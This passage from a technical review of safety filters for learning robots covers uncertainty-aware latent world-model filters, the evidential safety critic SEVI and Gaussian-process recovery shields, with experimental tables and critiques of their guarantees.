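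The guarantee also does not mean that the model's predictions are correct where the data are plentiful, or that reinforcement learning has found the right value. Seo and colleagues describe it as an assurance about one component and leave assurances about the whole system to future work. A new task policy can invalidate the guarantee's premise by producing trajectories unlike the held-out ones.

### Fewer failures, more interruptions

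To test how sparse data affects the filters, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 car drives that always avoided the danger with only 50 random ones. The original latent filter labelled 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states, in which the car was heading towards the obstacle, UNISafe raised the share of safe drives from 63% to 82%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starting states, however, the two filters were almost equal, at 98% and 97%.

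In a simulated manipulation task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
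| UNISafe with the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the original filter, but it overrode five times as many actions. The simpler measure of disagreement in the last row led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but many more timeouts. These results support separating noise from lack of data, mainly because doing so lets the robot finish its task more often. One run in five still failed with UNISafe, so treating unfamiliar situations as failures removes only some of the errors.

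For the physical robot experiment, the researchers trained with 720 Jenga trajectories, including 90 failures. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, with one of the two filters switched on. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. But the replayed actions could not change after an override, so the test does not measure how well the filter works with a task policy that adapts.

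### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Disagreement is useful only if the networks disagree where the model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a case where they agree even though the model is wrong. A simulated car enters a slippery zone that makes it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stays low because every image and steering command still resembles the training data. Filters based on earlier methods, including UNISafe, react too late, and the car hits an obstacle.

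Cao and Bansal measure the observed prediction error as the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the next image. Their filter draws a ball around the next predicted latent state and uses the lowest value *V* in the ball. The ball tends to grow, up to a fixed maximum, after an error larger than its radius and to shrink otherwise. In the slippery zone, the errors rise, the ball expands and the recovery policy takes over early enough to avoid the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures in a manipulation task and on hardware than with earlier latent filters.

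This revives the in-flight check of Fisac and colleagues, who compared measured disturbances with the interval behind their safe set. The new method also comes with a bound. With high probability over trajectories like those used for calibration, the share of steps whose error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

Here α is the target share, α_traj is a tolerance from the calibration, λ sets how fast the radius adapts, and *T* is the number of steps. With α = 0.1, α_traj = 0.05, λ = 0.05 and T = 200, the bound is about 25%. It limits prediction errors but does not directly limit collisions, which might all occur in the remaining quarter of the steps. Like Fisac and colleagues' check, the filter cannot react to an error until the robot encounters it.

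### What the camera does not show

The second weakness of the original filter, partial observation, can remain even with plentiful data. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C, but an ordinary colour camera does not measure temperature. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only this camera, but lifted it every time when a thermal camera was added.

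An ensemble is unlikely to detect this gap. The temperature's effects look like noise to networks that never receive the temperature as an input, and Seo and colleagues designed their disagreement measure to exclude noise.

Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received colour images but had to reconstruct thermal images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without the thermal camera, though often earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The extra training had apparently taught the recovery policy that lifting the pan helps, but the robot still could not tell from colour images when to lift it. In many trials, the filter trained without thermal images switched to the recovery policy, but that policy left the pan on the hotplate.

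In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once in 50 trials.

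Kim and colleagues corrected the optimism with a different conformal threshold. They calibrated it on 50 recorded spills, aiming to miss at most about 12% of similar ones. Seo and colleagues' threshold cannot provide this kind of limit, which is possible here because the failures are known and recorded. With either model, the robot then spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter allowed pouring in 60% of trials with the touch sensor but only 18% without it. Calibration made the filter without the touch sensor about as safe as the other one by making it refuse most harmless pours.

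### What the latent state leaves out

A danger can also be visible to the camera but missing from the latent state. A world model's encoder learns to keep what helps predict the next latent state, which may not include everything that matters for safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block stands at a random place. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

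A better classifier could not correct this, because two scenes with the same latent state must get the same decision. To estimate how many safe actions a filter must block as a result, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block all ten to prevent the collision. In the world model's latent space, about 97% of the safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one.

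The researchers compared this filter with two others. One used a world model that had also learned to predict the safety labels, and the other used a separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Source of the latent state | Accepted collisions with the block | Refused safe actions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
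| World model | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 3% | 16% | 72% |

In the first row, the filter met its 2% target over all dangerous actions, most of which involved walls, but it accepted 15% of those in which the ball would hit the block. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. Adding safety labels to the world model's own training hardly helped, possibly because the prediction task still largely determined what information the encoder kept. The comparison covers only one maze and one type of world model. The calibration used random actions, but a planner may propose different kinds of dangerous actions.

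## SEVI: switching to recovery when the safety critic is uncertain

A safety critic outputs a risk estimate for any image and action, even ones unlike its training data. Suppose a robot has learned to plug in a USB connector while the cable lies to one side, and someone then moves the cable across the socket. If the critic now estimates a risk of 0.05, Recovery RL treats that estimate the same way whether it is based on many safe attempts or only on how the network happens to extrapolate.

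In *SEVI*, short for Safe Evidential Real-World Reinforcement Learning, Shithil and Liu (2026) keep the structure of Recovery RL but train a safety critic that estimates both the risk and how well the data support that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or the support is weak. Like UNISafe, SEVI treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous, but it doesn't use a world model.

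### A critic with four outputs

The critic learns from the same kind of target as Recovery RL's, a discounted estimate *y* of the chance of a future violation. SEVI limits *y* to between 0.01 and 0.99 and converts it to log-odds, z = ln(y/(1 − y)), which range from −4.6 to 4.6. It then applies a technique from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which treats *z* as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers:

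- *m*, the best estimate of the mean;
- ν, the evidence for *m*, which acts like a number of measurements;
- α and β, which describe the noise, with an expected variance of β/(α − 1).

The estimated risk is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the epistemic uncertainty is

u = β / (ν(α − 1)).

This uncertainty is the noise variance divided by the evidence ν, so it shrinks as evidence grows, just as the variance of an average shrinks with more measurements. With m = −2, α = 2 and β = 0.5, the estimated risk is about 0.12 and the noise variance is 0.5. The uncertainty is then 0.05 if ν is 10 and 1 if ν is 0.5, although the estimated risk is the same.

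Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed targets under these outputs, with a penalty proportional to |z − m|·(2ν + α). The penalty is large where the network assigns high evidence to a wrong prediction, so training lowers ν there. SEVI trains two such critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates.

Averaging log-odds can understate the risk of a rare failure. Suppose an action leads to a violation at the next step one time in five and is otherwise harmless. The average risk is about 0.2. In log-odds, the targets are about 3.9 and −4.6, and their weighted average of −2.9 corresponds to a risk of only 0.05. A critic that learns this average underestimates the danger however much data it has, and the error would not show up as high epistemic uncertainty.

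### Two triggers for recovery

SEVI overrides the task policy's action if

risk ≥ τ_risk or u ≥ τ_epi.

For USB insertion, the two thresholds are 0.65 and 0.45. In the example with a risk of 0.12, the robot would carry out the action if ν were 10 and switch to the recovery policy if ν were 0.5.

Because the critic's discount factor is 0.99, even a seemingly high risk threshold lets a violation that is certain to happen trigger recovery up to 42 steps ahead, or 4.2 seconds at the robot's ten decisions per second. Recovery RL's original settings gave two to eight steps.

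To set the thresholds for each task, Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts held out from training. They tried pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions, excluding pairs that accepted or rejected almost everything. The thresholds stayed fixed during online training. Moving both by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 9% in every task, but this test did not measure the effect on the number of unsafe events. The procedure also provides no error rate for new rollouts, unlike the conformal thresholds of Seo and colleagues or Kim and colleagues.

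### Learning recovery from people

The recovery policy learns only from demonstrations in which people steered the robot by remote control from a position close to failure, for example with the connector stuck, back to a low-risk one. The researchers recorded 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the physical robot.

SEVI avoids learning recovery online because the robot would have to experiment in states where a wrong move can cause damage or require a person to step in. A recovery policy also has a narrower job than the task policy because it only has to move the connector out of a bad position, not insert it into the socket. A few hundred demonstrations can therefore cover much of what it needs.

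The training algorithm, TD3+BC, rewards actions that the critic estimates to be low-risk and penalises departures from what the person did. The penalty protects against a weakness of Recovery RL, whose recovery policy can drift toward actions with mistakenly low risk estimates. The method requires people to demonstrate recoveries from states close to failure, and the range of recoveries they demonstrate limits how good the policy can be.

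The uncertainty estimate affects when recovery starts but not what the recovery policy does. If an unfamiliar scene triggers an override, the recovery policy acts in that same scene, and SEVI does not check the recovery action. UNISafe, by contrast, halts the robot when even the recovery action is too uncertain.

### Three hours at a time on a robot arm

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and one physical task. In Block Plucking, an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In Transport Nut, the arm carries a square nut to a peg and fits it on. In the physical task, a Franka Research 3 arm picks up a USB connector and inserts it into a slot on a motherboard. Entering a forbidden region of the board or pressing too hard counts as unsafe.

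The task policy starts from 50 successful demonstrations and continues to learn online with SERL, an existing software package for reinforcement learning on physical robots. Each method was run with five random seeds per simulated task and in three three-hour sessions on the robot. The table shows the final policy's success rate and the average number of unsafe events per training run.

| Method | Block Plucking: success / unsafe events | Transport Nut: success / unsafe events | USB insertion: success / unsafe events |
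|---|---|---|---|
| SERL without a filter | 0.67 / 270 | 0.52 / 450 | 0.71 / 56 |
| Penalty for violations | 0.71 / 281 | 0.55 / 410 | 0.70 / 37 |
| Recovery with an ordinary critic | 0.75 / 220 | 0.61 / 358 | 0.68 / 35 |
| SEVI, risk trigger only | 0.77 / 234 | 0.63 / 360 | 0.66 / 32 |
| SEVI, both triggers | 0.81 / 154 | 0.67 / 310 | 0.83 / 15 |

On USB insertion, SEVI had 57% fewer unsafe events than the recovery baseline and a success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.68. The baseline uses a critic trained as in SQRL but the same recovery policy as SEVI, so the comparison isolates the effect of the critic and the switching rule. The difference in unsafe events is large compared with the standard deviations between sessions, which were three and four events. On Transport Nut, SEVI reduced unsafe events by only 13.4%.

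With the risk trigger alone, SEVI's critic did about as well as the ordinary one, so the improvement comes mainly from the uncertainty trigger. Across the three tasks, using both triggers led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. The risk trigger is still needed because the critic may have ample data showing that an action is dangerous, in which case its uncertainty is low and only the risk estimate can stop the action.

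Even with both triggers, SEVI's 15 unsafe events in three hours averaged one every 12 minutes. This count excludes failures before online training. The 50 failed rollouts used to set the USB thresholds alone outnumber the roughly 45 unsafe events across SEVI's three sessions.

Speed was one reason for choosing an evidential critic. On the USB task, it takes 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary critic and 8.2 for an ensemble of five. But a robot that decides ten times per second has 100 milliseconds per decision, so the ensemble would also have been fast enough. The time saved matters more when the control loop is faster or the computer is less powerful than the workstation used in these tests.

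### Switching back and forth

Early in training, SEVI can fall into the loop of repeated overrides that Wang and colleagues describe. It returns control as soon as the task policy's proposal passes both checks, so a drop in risk from 0.66 to 0.64 is enough. In addition, the task policy learns from the actions the robot carried out, so it gets no direct data about the proposals SEVI rejected. In the one session whose learning curve the paper plots, overrides became less frequent as the task policy improved, but Shithil and Liu still list repeated switching as a limitation.

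Setting a lower risk threshold for ending recovery than for starting it can reduce repeated switching between the task and recovery policies. *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule on a small wheeled robot that drives among pedestrians. Recovery starts when a learned risk score reaches 0.634 and ends only when the score falls to half that value. Training also penalizes the recovery policy if the robot collides or runs out of time after the task policy resumes. In 24 physical runs, adding recovery reduced collisions from five to one but increased timeouts from zero to three. The experiment compares the whole recovery system with no recovery, so it does not show how much the lower return threshold contributed.

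### Unsafe trajectories without a warning

The researchers also tested the critic on recorded trajectories from both familiar and changed scenes. For the USB task, they added new objects and rearranged the cables. In simulation, they moved the camera and the blocks, or placed the nut and peg differently. The table gives the share of unsafe trajectories that SEVI detected and the share of safe ones it let pass.

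| Task | Familiar scenes: unsafe detected / safe passed | Changed scenes: unsafe detected / safe passed |
|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | 92% / 94% | 73% / 88% |
| Transport Nut | 66% / 83% | 48% / 83% |
| USB insertion | 82% / 86% | 57% / 91% |

In changed scenes, SEVI thus missed 43% of the unsafe USB trajectories and 52% of the unsafe Transport Nut trajectories. If 10% of attempts in such scenes would end in a violation without a filter, and the same detection rates applied, 4.3% of USB attempts would still end in one even if every recovery worked. A filter with these detection rates can roughly halve failures, but using it would not justify a claim that failures are rare. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not formally guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

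The other critics also missed many unsafe trajectories. On changed USB scenes, the ordinary critic detected 51% of unsafe trajectories and the ensemble 43%. SEVI's larger advantage over the ordinary critic was in false alarms, which fell from 35% to 9% of safe trajectories. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. On changed Transport Nut scenes, it detected 55% of unsafe trajectories, compared with 48% for SEVI, but it also raised false alarms on 46% of safe trajectories, compared with 17% for SEVI.

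On changed USB scenes, SEVI let 64% of safe trajectories pass with only the risk trigger and 91% with both triggers. The paper does not explain this increase. If everything else stayed the same, a second trigger could only add alarms, so the two versions must have differed in something else, perhaps the risk threshold. This part of the comparison therefore does not measure the effect of uncertainty alone.

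The missed trajectories were easy to recognise as unfamiliar. The researchers measured how far the critic's internal features were from those of familiar rollouts, scaled by their normal variation. This distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar USB scenes and exceeded 8.5 in changed ones. Rejecting every scene beyond a distance of 5 would have stopped all the unsafe trajectories in the changed scenes, but also all the safe ones. SEVI's uncertainty threshold lets the robot keep working in new scenes but misses some failures.

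### Does the formula measure lack of data?

Several researchers dispute that evidential methods measure epistemic uncertainty at all. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) analyses the formula that SEVI uses and shows that the main part of the training objective cannot determine ν, because that part depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν.

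In the earlier example, α = 2, ν = 10 and β = 0.5 gave an uncertainty of 0.05. With α unchanged, ν = 0.2 and β = 0.092 give the same predicted distribution of targets, so the network fits the data equally well, but the uncertainty is 0.46. The USB robot switches to recovery at 0.46 but not at 0.05.

The penalty on evidence then influences which pair the network learns. The penalty lowers ν faster where errors are large, so Meinert and colleagues conclude that ν mostly reflects how quickly the network learned in each region. Regions with little data often have a low ν, but only its relative values are meaningful. The formula for noise was also wrong in their test, where the estimate peaked at about 0.7 although the noise in the data had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere.

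The problem extends beyond this one formula. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the training objectives proposed for such networks do not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The training examples contain outcomes but not the correct level of uncertainty about each prediction. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, measured this uncertainty directly by training an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh data sets and recording how much its predictions varied. The evidential estimates differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no data.

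*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that the epistemic uncertainty of evidential classifiers stayed almost constant as the training data grew, even as their accuracy improved. The paper argues that these methods work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but that their uncertainty estimates have no statistical meaning.

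SEVI's own tests address part of this criticism. Shithil and Liu recorded 200 failures in which the robot got stuck between two ports on the motherboard, and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them. On 50 further failures of the same kind, the uncertainty fell consistently as the training data increased. Shen and colleagues found otherwise, although their experiments concerned classification and SEVI's critic performs regression. The test covers only one region. It also doesn't rule out the explanation by Meinert and colleagues, because more data also reduce the prediction errors, so the penalty would push ν down less.

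The critic was also better calibrated than its competitors on the USB task. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a critic is 70% confident in each of 100 predictions and 60 are right, the gap is 0.1. SEVI's average gap was 0.07 in familiar scenes and 0.09 in changed ones, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for the ensemble. This is good evidence that its confidence is useful on this task. But calibration only compares confidence with outcomes, so it cannot show whether *u* measures lack of data or some other source of error.

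A useful ranking of uncertainty may be enough to decide when to switch to a recovery policy. Meinert and colleagues consider the method valuable when high uncertainty only triggers a fallback, such as human supervision, because the exact value then matters less. SEVI uses the method this way and sets the threshold from held-out rollouts instead of interpreting the number directly. But the ranking must still hold in new scenes, and the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists overconfidence on inputs far from the training data among the known weaknesses of evidential methods. An overconfident critic would fail to trigger recovery in the situations that SEVI's second threshold is meant to cover.

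## A recovery shield with a probability bound under learned dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) derives an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation for a robot that learns its dynamics while it acts. SEVI has no such bound. But the robot learns only its dynamics model and its task policy, so an engineer has to supply the backup policy and an invariant set for it.

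### Shielding with a known model

The method extends model predictive shielding (MPS), which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed for robots with known, deterministic dynamics. The shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy and allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches the invariant set within *N* steps without leaving the admissible set.

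For a running robot, the invariant set could contain the states in which it stands upright at rest. One part of the backup policy stops the robot, and another keeps it standing. The stopping part can be any policy, even one trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield checks its effect before every action. A poor stopping policy causes more overrides but no violations. The robot does not have to stop completely, since the task policy can resume as soon as one of its actions passes the check.

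Safety follows by induction, as it does for the stored plans of Koller and colleagues. The robot starts in the invariant set, and if an action later fails the check, an earlier simulation has already found a way back. The shield checks only the trajectory ahead, so its computation grows in proportion to *N* rather than exponentially with the number of state variables.

All this depends on the simulation matching the robot. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples is 1.05 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, and the model assumes a braking rate of 2 m/s². The predicted stopping distance is 1 m. If the real braking rate is only 1.8 m/s², the cart needs 1.11 m and hits the wall.

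*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends model predictive shielding to random dynamics, although Goodall and Belardinelli object that its heuristics break the guarantee. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a planner to search for a recovery path that also earns reward. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that all these variants need a description of the safe states.

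Another variant, statistical model predictive shielding, handles randomness by simulating the recovery many times with a known random model. To conclude with confidence 1 − δ that a recovery fails with a probability of at most ε, it needs

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) + 1

simulated recoveries, all of them successful. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, this is about 46,000 simulations before every single action.

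### A given backup policy and a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli replace both the known model and the sampling. Their backup policy is linear, which means it corrects each deviation from an equilibrium, such as an upright pole, in proportion to its size. The engineer must also supply an invariant set, which the robot never leaves under this policy, whatever the disturbances and measurement errors. In the experiments, the researchers computed the policy from a linear approximation of the simulated system's equations, and for most tasks they derived the invariant set from those equations too. They therefore designed the backup policy with knowledge of the dynamics, although the shield's model has to learn them.

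The learned part is a set of Gaussian processes, one for each state variable, that predict how the variable changes in one step. They start without a physical model. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the state after the task policy's action.
2. It repeats the prediction under the backup policy up to step *N*.
3. Around each mean, it forms the ellipsoid of states *x* with (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ z².
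4. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the admissible set and the last one lies in the invariant set.

The permitted risk ε of a single check determines *z* through Φ(z) = 1 − ε, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For ε = 0.0001, *z* is about 3.72, but the paper's listed setting is 3.82, which is slightly stricter. In the pole-balancing task, the angle must stay below 0.2095 radians. With *z* = 3.82, a predicted angle of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the ellipsoid extends to 0.188 and passes the check. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it extends to 0.226, and the backup policy takes over.

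#### Moment matching

From the second step on, the input to the model is uncertain. When a normally distributed state passes through a nonlinear function, the result is no longer normal, and its exact distribution usually has no simple formula. Moment matching computes the mean and covariance of the result and treats it as normal. For the kernel used here and a linear backup policy, the mean and covariance have exact formulas, so the shield needs no random samples. Koller and colleagues instead add a worst-case error at every step, which is safer but makes the regions grow faster.

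The mean and covariance do not determine how likely extreme values are. Suppose a state variable *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the dynamics turn *x* into x + x²/2. The next state has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.1002. A normal variable with this mean and standard deviation exceeds 0.378 with a probability of 0.0001. The true probability is almost 0.0006, because the squared term stretches the upper end of the distribution. A shield that used this normal approximation with a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 would underestimate the risk of exceeding 0.378 by a factor of nearly six.

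### From step risks to an episode bound

The first of the paper's two theorems takes the checks as correct and adds up their risks. It assumes that

- the backup policy never leaves the invariant set,
- every episode starts in the invariant set, and the invariant set lies inside the admissible set,
- the permitted risks of all the steps in an episode add up to ε.

The probability of any violation during the episode is then at most ε. The proof repeats Bastani's induction, except that each check has a small chance of being wrong. The probability that at least one check is wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent.

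An episode in Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, has up to 1,000 steps. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the risks sum to at most 0.1, so the probability of an episode without a violation is at least 0.90. Raising this bound to 0.999 would require a per-step risk of one in a million, which means a *z* of about 4.75. The larger *z* takes no extra computation, but it widens every ellipsoid and causes more overrides. If an episode never ends, the permitted risk can shrink from step to step so that the sum stays finite, but the ellipsoids then keep growing.

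The caption of the results table gives the step risk as 0.00001, ten times lower, which is probably a misprint. The listed bounds for pole balancing (0.98 over 200 steps) and the mountain-car task (0.90 over 1,000 steps) both match a step risk of 0.0001, whereas 0.00001 would give 0.998 and 0.99. The paper also states that checking a risk of 0.00001 by simulation would take 46,000 samples, but the formula gives about 460,000 for that risk and 46,000 for 0.0001. The two road tasks have a listed bound of 0.99, which fits neither value if episodes can last 200 steps, as the appendix states.

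Some experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions. In the obstacle tasks, where a point has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden zone, Goodall and Belardinelli take the whole state space as the invariant set, including the forbidden zone. They reason that a point that can stop in time is safe. But the backup policy corrects only the point's velocity, and small disturbances keep changing that velocity, so a stopped point can slowly drift into a nearby obstacle.

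### What the learned model must satisfy

The second theorem states when a check with the learned model is good enough for the first. Its assumptions are that

- the true dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs,
- with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the models are well calibrated, so that at every step of the recovery and for every allowed disturbance, the prediction error is at most a constant β times the sum of the predicted variances,
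- the higher moments of the true state distribution, such as skewness and kurtosis, are negligible.

If all the ellipsoids then lie in the admissible set and one of them lies in the invariant set, the state counts as recoverable, with a risk of at most ε per check. The resulting episode bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds in the results table don't account for δ. If δ were 0.05, Hopper's bound of 0.90 would fall to about 0.85 overall.

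The calibration assumption resembles the confidence intervals of Berkenkamp and colleagues, and the paper's appendix derives it from the same kind of smoothness bound. However, the shield sets the width of its ellipsoids from *z* alone and never uses β. This would be correct only if the model's normal distributions were correct, which is a stronger requirement than a bound on the error, because if β is larger than *z*, the true state could lie outside the ellipsoid.

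#### Testing for higher moments

To support the last assumption, Goodall and Belardinelli drew 5,000 samples from the learned model at each step of a recovery and tested them for normality. They conclude that skewness and kurtosis are mostly negligible, with some marginal failures. This is fair for pole balancing, where 3 of the 22 listed steps failed, since two tests per step at the 5% level would produce about two failures by chance. It does not fit the obstacle tasks, where 26 of 41 steps failed, including every step from the twelfth on. Many of the failed steps had p-values that round to zero. The strongest skewness is roughly that of the x + x²/2 example, if all of it lies in one direction.

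The researchers suggest that their approximate sampling procedure may have caused some of the failures. Passing the test would also be weak evidence, because at a risk of 0.0001 only one sample in 10,000 should fall in the part of the distribution that matters, and a set of 5,000 contains an average of 0.5 such samples. The samples also come from the learned model, so the test cannot detect a difference between the model and the real system. The paper lists no such test for Hopper, where the dynamics change abruptly when the foot hits the ground.

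### One quantile for a whole recovery

Even with a perfect model and exactly normal distributions, the check falls short of what the theorem requires. The appendix's proof states that each ellipsoid contains at least 1 − ε of the probability, but this is false because *z* is taken from the one-dimensional normal distribution. At z = 3.82, about 0.013% of the probability lies outside the interval for a single variable, counting both tails. The share outside the ellipsoid is about 0.6% with four variables and about 20% with Hopper's eleven.

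This error matters less than it seems because the state can leave the ellipsoid without breaking a constraint. If the ellipsoid just touches a flat limit, such as a maximum angle, the predicted mean is *z* standard deviations from that limit. The probability of crossing it is 1 − Φ(z), no matter how many other variables there are. For a single convex obstacle, the same value is an upper bound on the probability of hitting it, because a plane can separate the obstacle from the ellipsoid. The one-dimensional quantile is therefore correct for one such constraint at one step.

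The proof considers each ellipsoid separately, so the bound does not cover several constraints or steps together. The paper defines a recoverable state as one from which the whole sequence stays admissible and reaches the invariant set, and ε is supposed to limit the risk for that sequence. But if a variable lies midway between two limits, each *z* standard deviations away, the risk at that step is already 2ε. If the errors at 20 successive steps were independent and each ellipsoid just touched one limit, the total risk would be close to 20ε.

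Pole balancing has four limits, two on the cart's position and two on the pole's angle, so a 20-step recovery has 80 chances to cross a limit. Suppose the sides of the invariant set add another 20. Summing all 100 risks bounds the failure probability of one check at 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Over 200 checks, the bound rises to 2, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

The actual risk is probably much lower, since most predictions stay far from most limits and errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. Dividing the permitted risk by 100 would close the gap, and only requires raising *z* from 3.82 to 4.75, which widens the ellipsoids by about 24%. But the listed bounds do not include this correction, so the proof as written does not establish them. The sampling method does not have this gap, because it counts a simulated recovery that breaks any constraint at any step as a failure.

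### No violations after training, some before

Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield on ten simulated tasks with five random seeds each. They compared it with two earlier shields and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that limit only the expected cost. PPO-Lagrangian does this by adjusting a penalty on violations during training. The table gives the return and the share of violation-free episodes at the end of training for five of the tasks.

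| Task | New shield | MPS | Dynamic MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing with a target speed | 30.7 / 1.000 | 43.2 / 1.000 | 65.1 / 1.000 | 152.0 / 0.980 | 171.0 / 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3 / 1.000 | 85.1 / 1.000 | 81.2 / 1.000 | −30.4 / 0.995 | 73.2 / 0.884 |
| Obstacle on the way to the goal | 22.9 / 1.000 | −1.8 / 1.000 | 20.2 / 1.000 | 15.3 / 0.939 | 34.2 / 0.000 |
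| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 / 1.000 | 22.7 / 1.000 | 22.8 / 1.000 | 22.9 / 0.974 | 22.9 / 0.000 |
| Hopper | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,005 / 0.976 | 624 / 0.000 |

The new shield had no violations in any of the ten tasks at this stage. Among methods with no violations, it earned the highest return in five tasks and tied for the highest in two more. In three of those five, however, its lead over Dynamic MPS was smaller than the standard error. The comparison is also uneven because MPS and Dynamic MPS used the true dynamics and ran without disturbances or measurement noise, and CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup policy or invariant set.

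In pole balancing with a target speed, the theorem guarantees safety in at least 98% of episodes. CPO was safe in 98% of episodes without any guarantee, and had five times the shield's return. The shield's measured safety was better than its bound, apparently because it blocked most of the movement that the task rewards.

#### Violations before the model was calibrated

The perfect scores apply only to the end of training. Earlier, the shielded robot violated constraints, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to imperfect calibration. If the backup policy keeps the robot in the invariant set, a violation can happen only after the shield allows a task action it should have blocked. The early models must therefore have been overconfident, although a Gaussian process with little data should be uncertain and cause many overrides. This is possibly because the researchers fitted the kernel settings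 to the same few data points.

The algorithm also starts by collecting random experience, before the shield has a model to check actions with. The theorem does not cover this phase because it assumes calibrated models. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with a prior physical model and an initial safe region. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces a similar difficulty because its shield estimates transition probabilities from data. Improving those estimates may require the agent to try actions that the current shield forbids, which creates a trade-off between safety and exploration.

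Once calibrated, the learned model speeds up training. The task policy trains in imagined 16-step rollouts that start from recorded states, as in SMBPO. In pole balancing, it reached the best possible return more than ten times faster than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. An imagined failure ends the rollout and sets later rewards to zero, without the added penalty used in SMBPO. The task policy was still unsafe on its own at the end of training, so the robot has to keep its shield.

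The shield is also too slow for a physical robot balancing a pole. In Goodall and Belardinelli's timings for that task, selecting an action took 1.7 seconds with a 20-step recovery and 6.5 seconds with a 100-step one. Sampling was much slower, taking 36 and 116 seconds respectively with 5,000 simulations, which would support a risk bound of only about 0.0009 per check. Gaussian processes also become computationally demanding beyond about 20 state variables. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* aims at larger systems with a learned linear model of either the original state or a larger set of features computed from it.

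### Hopper stands still

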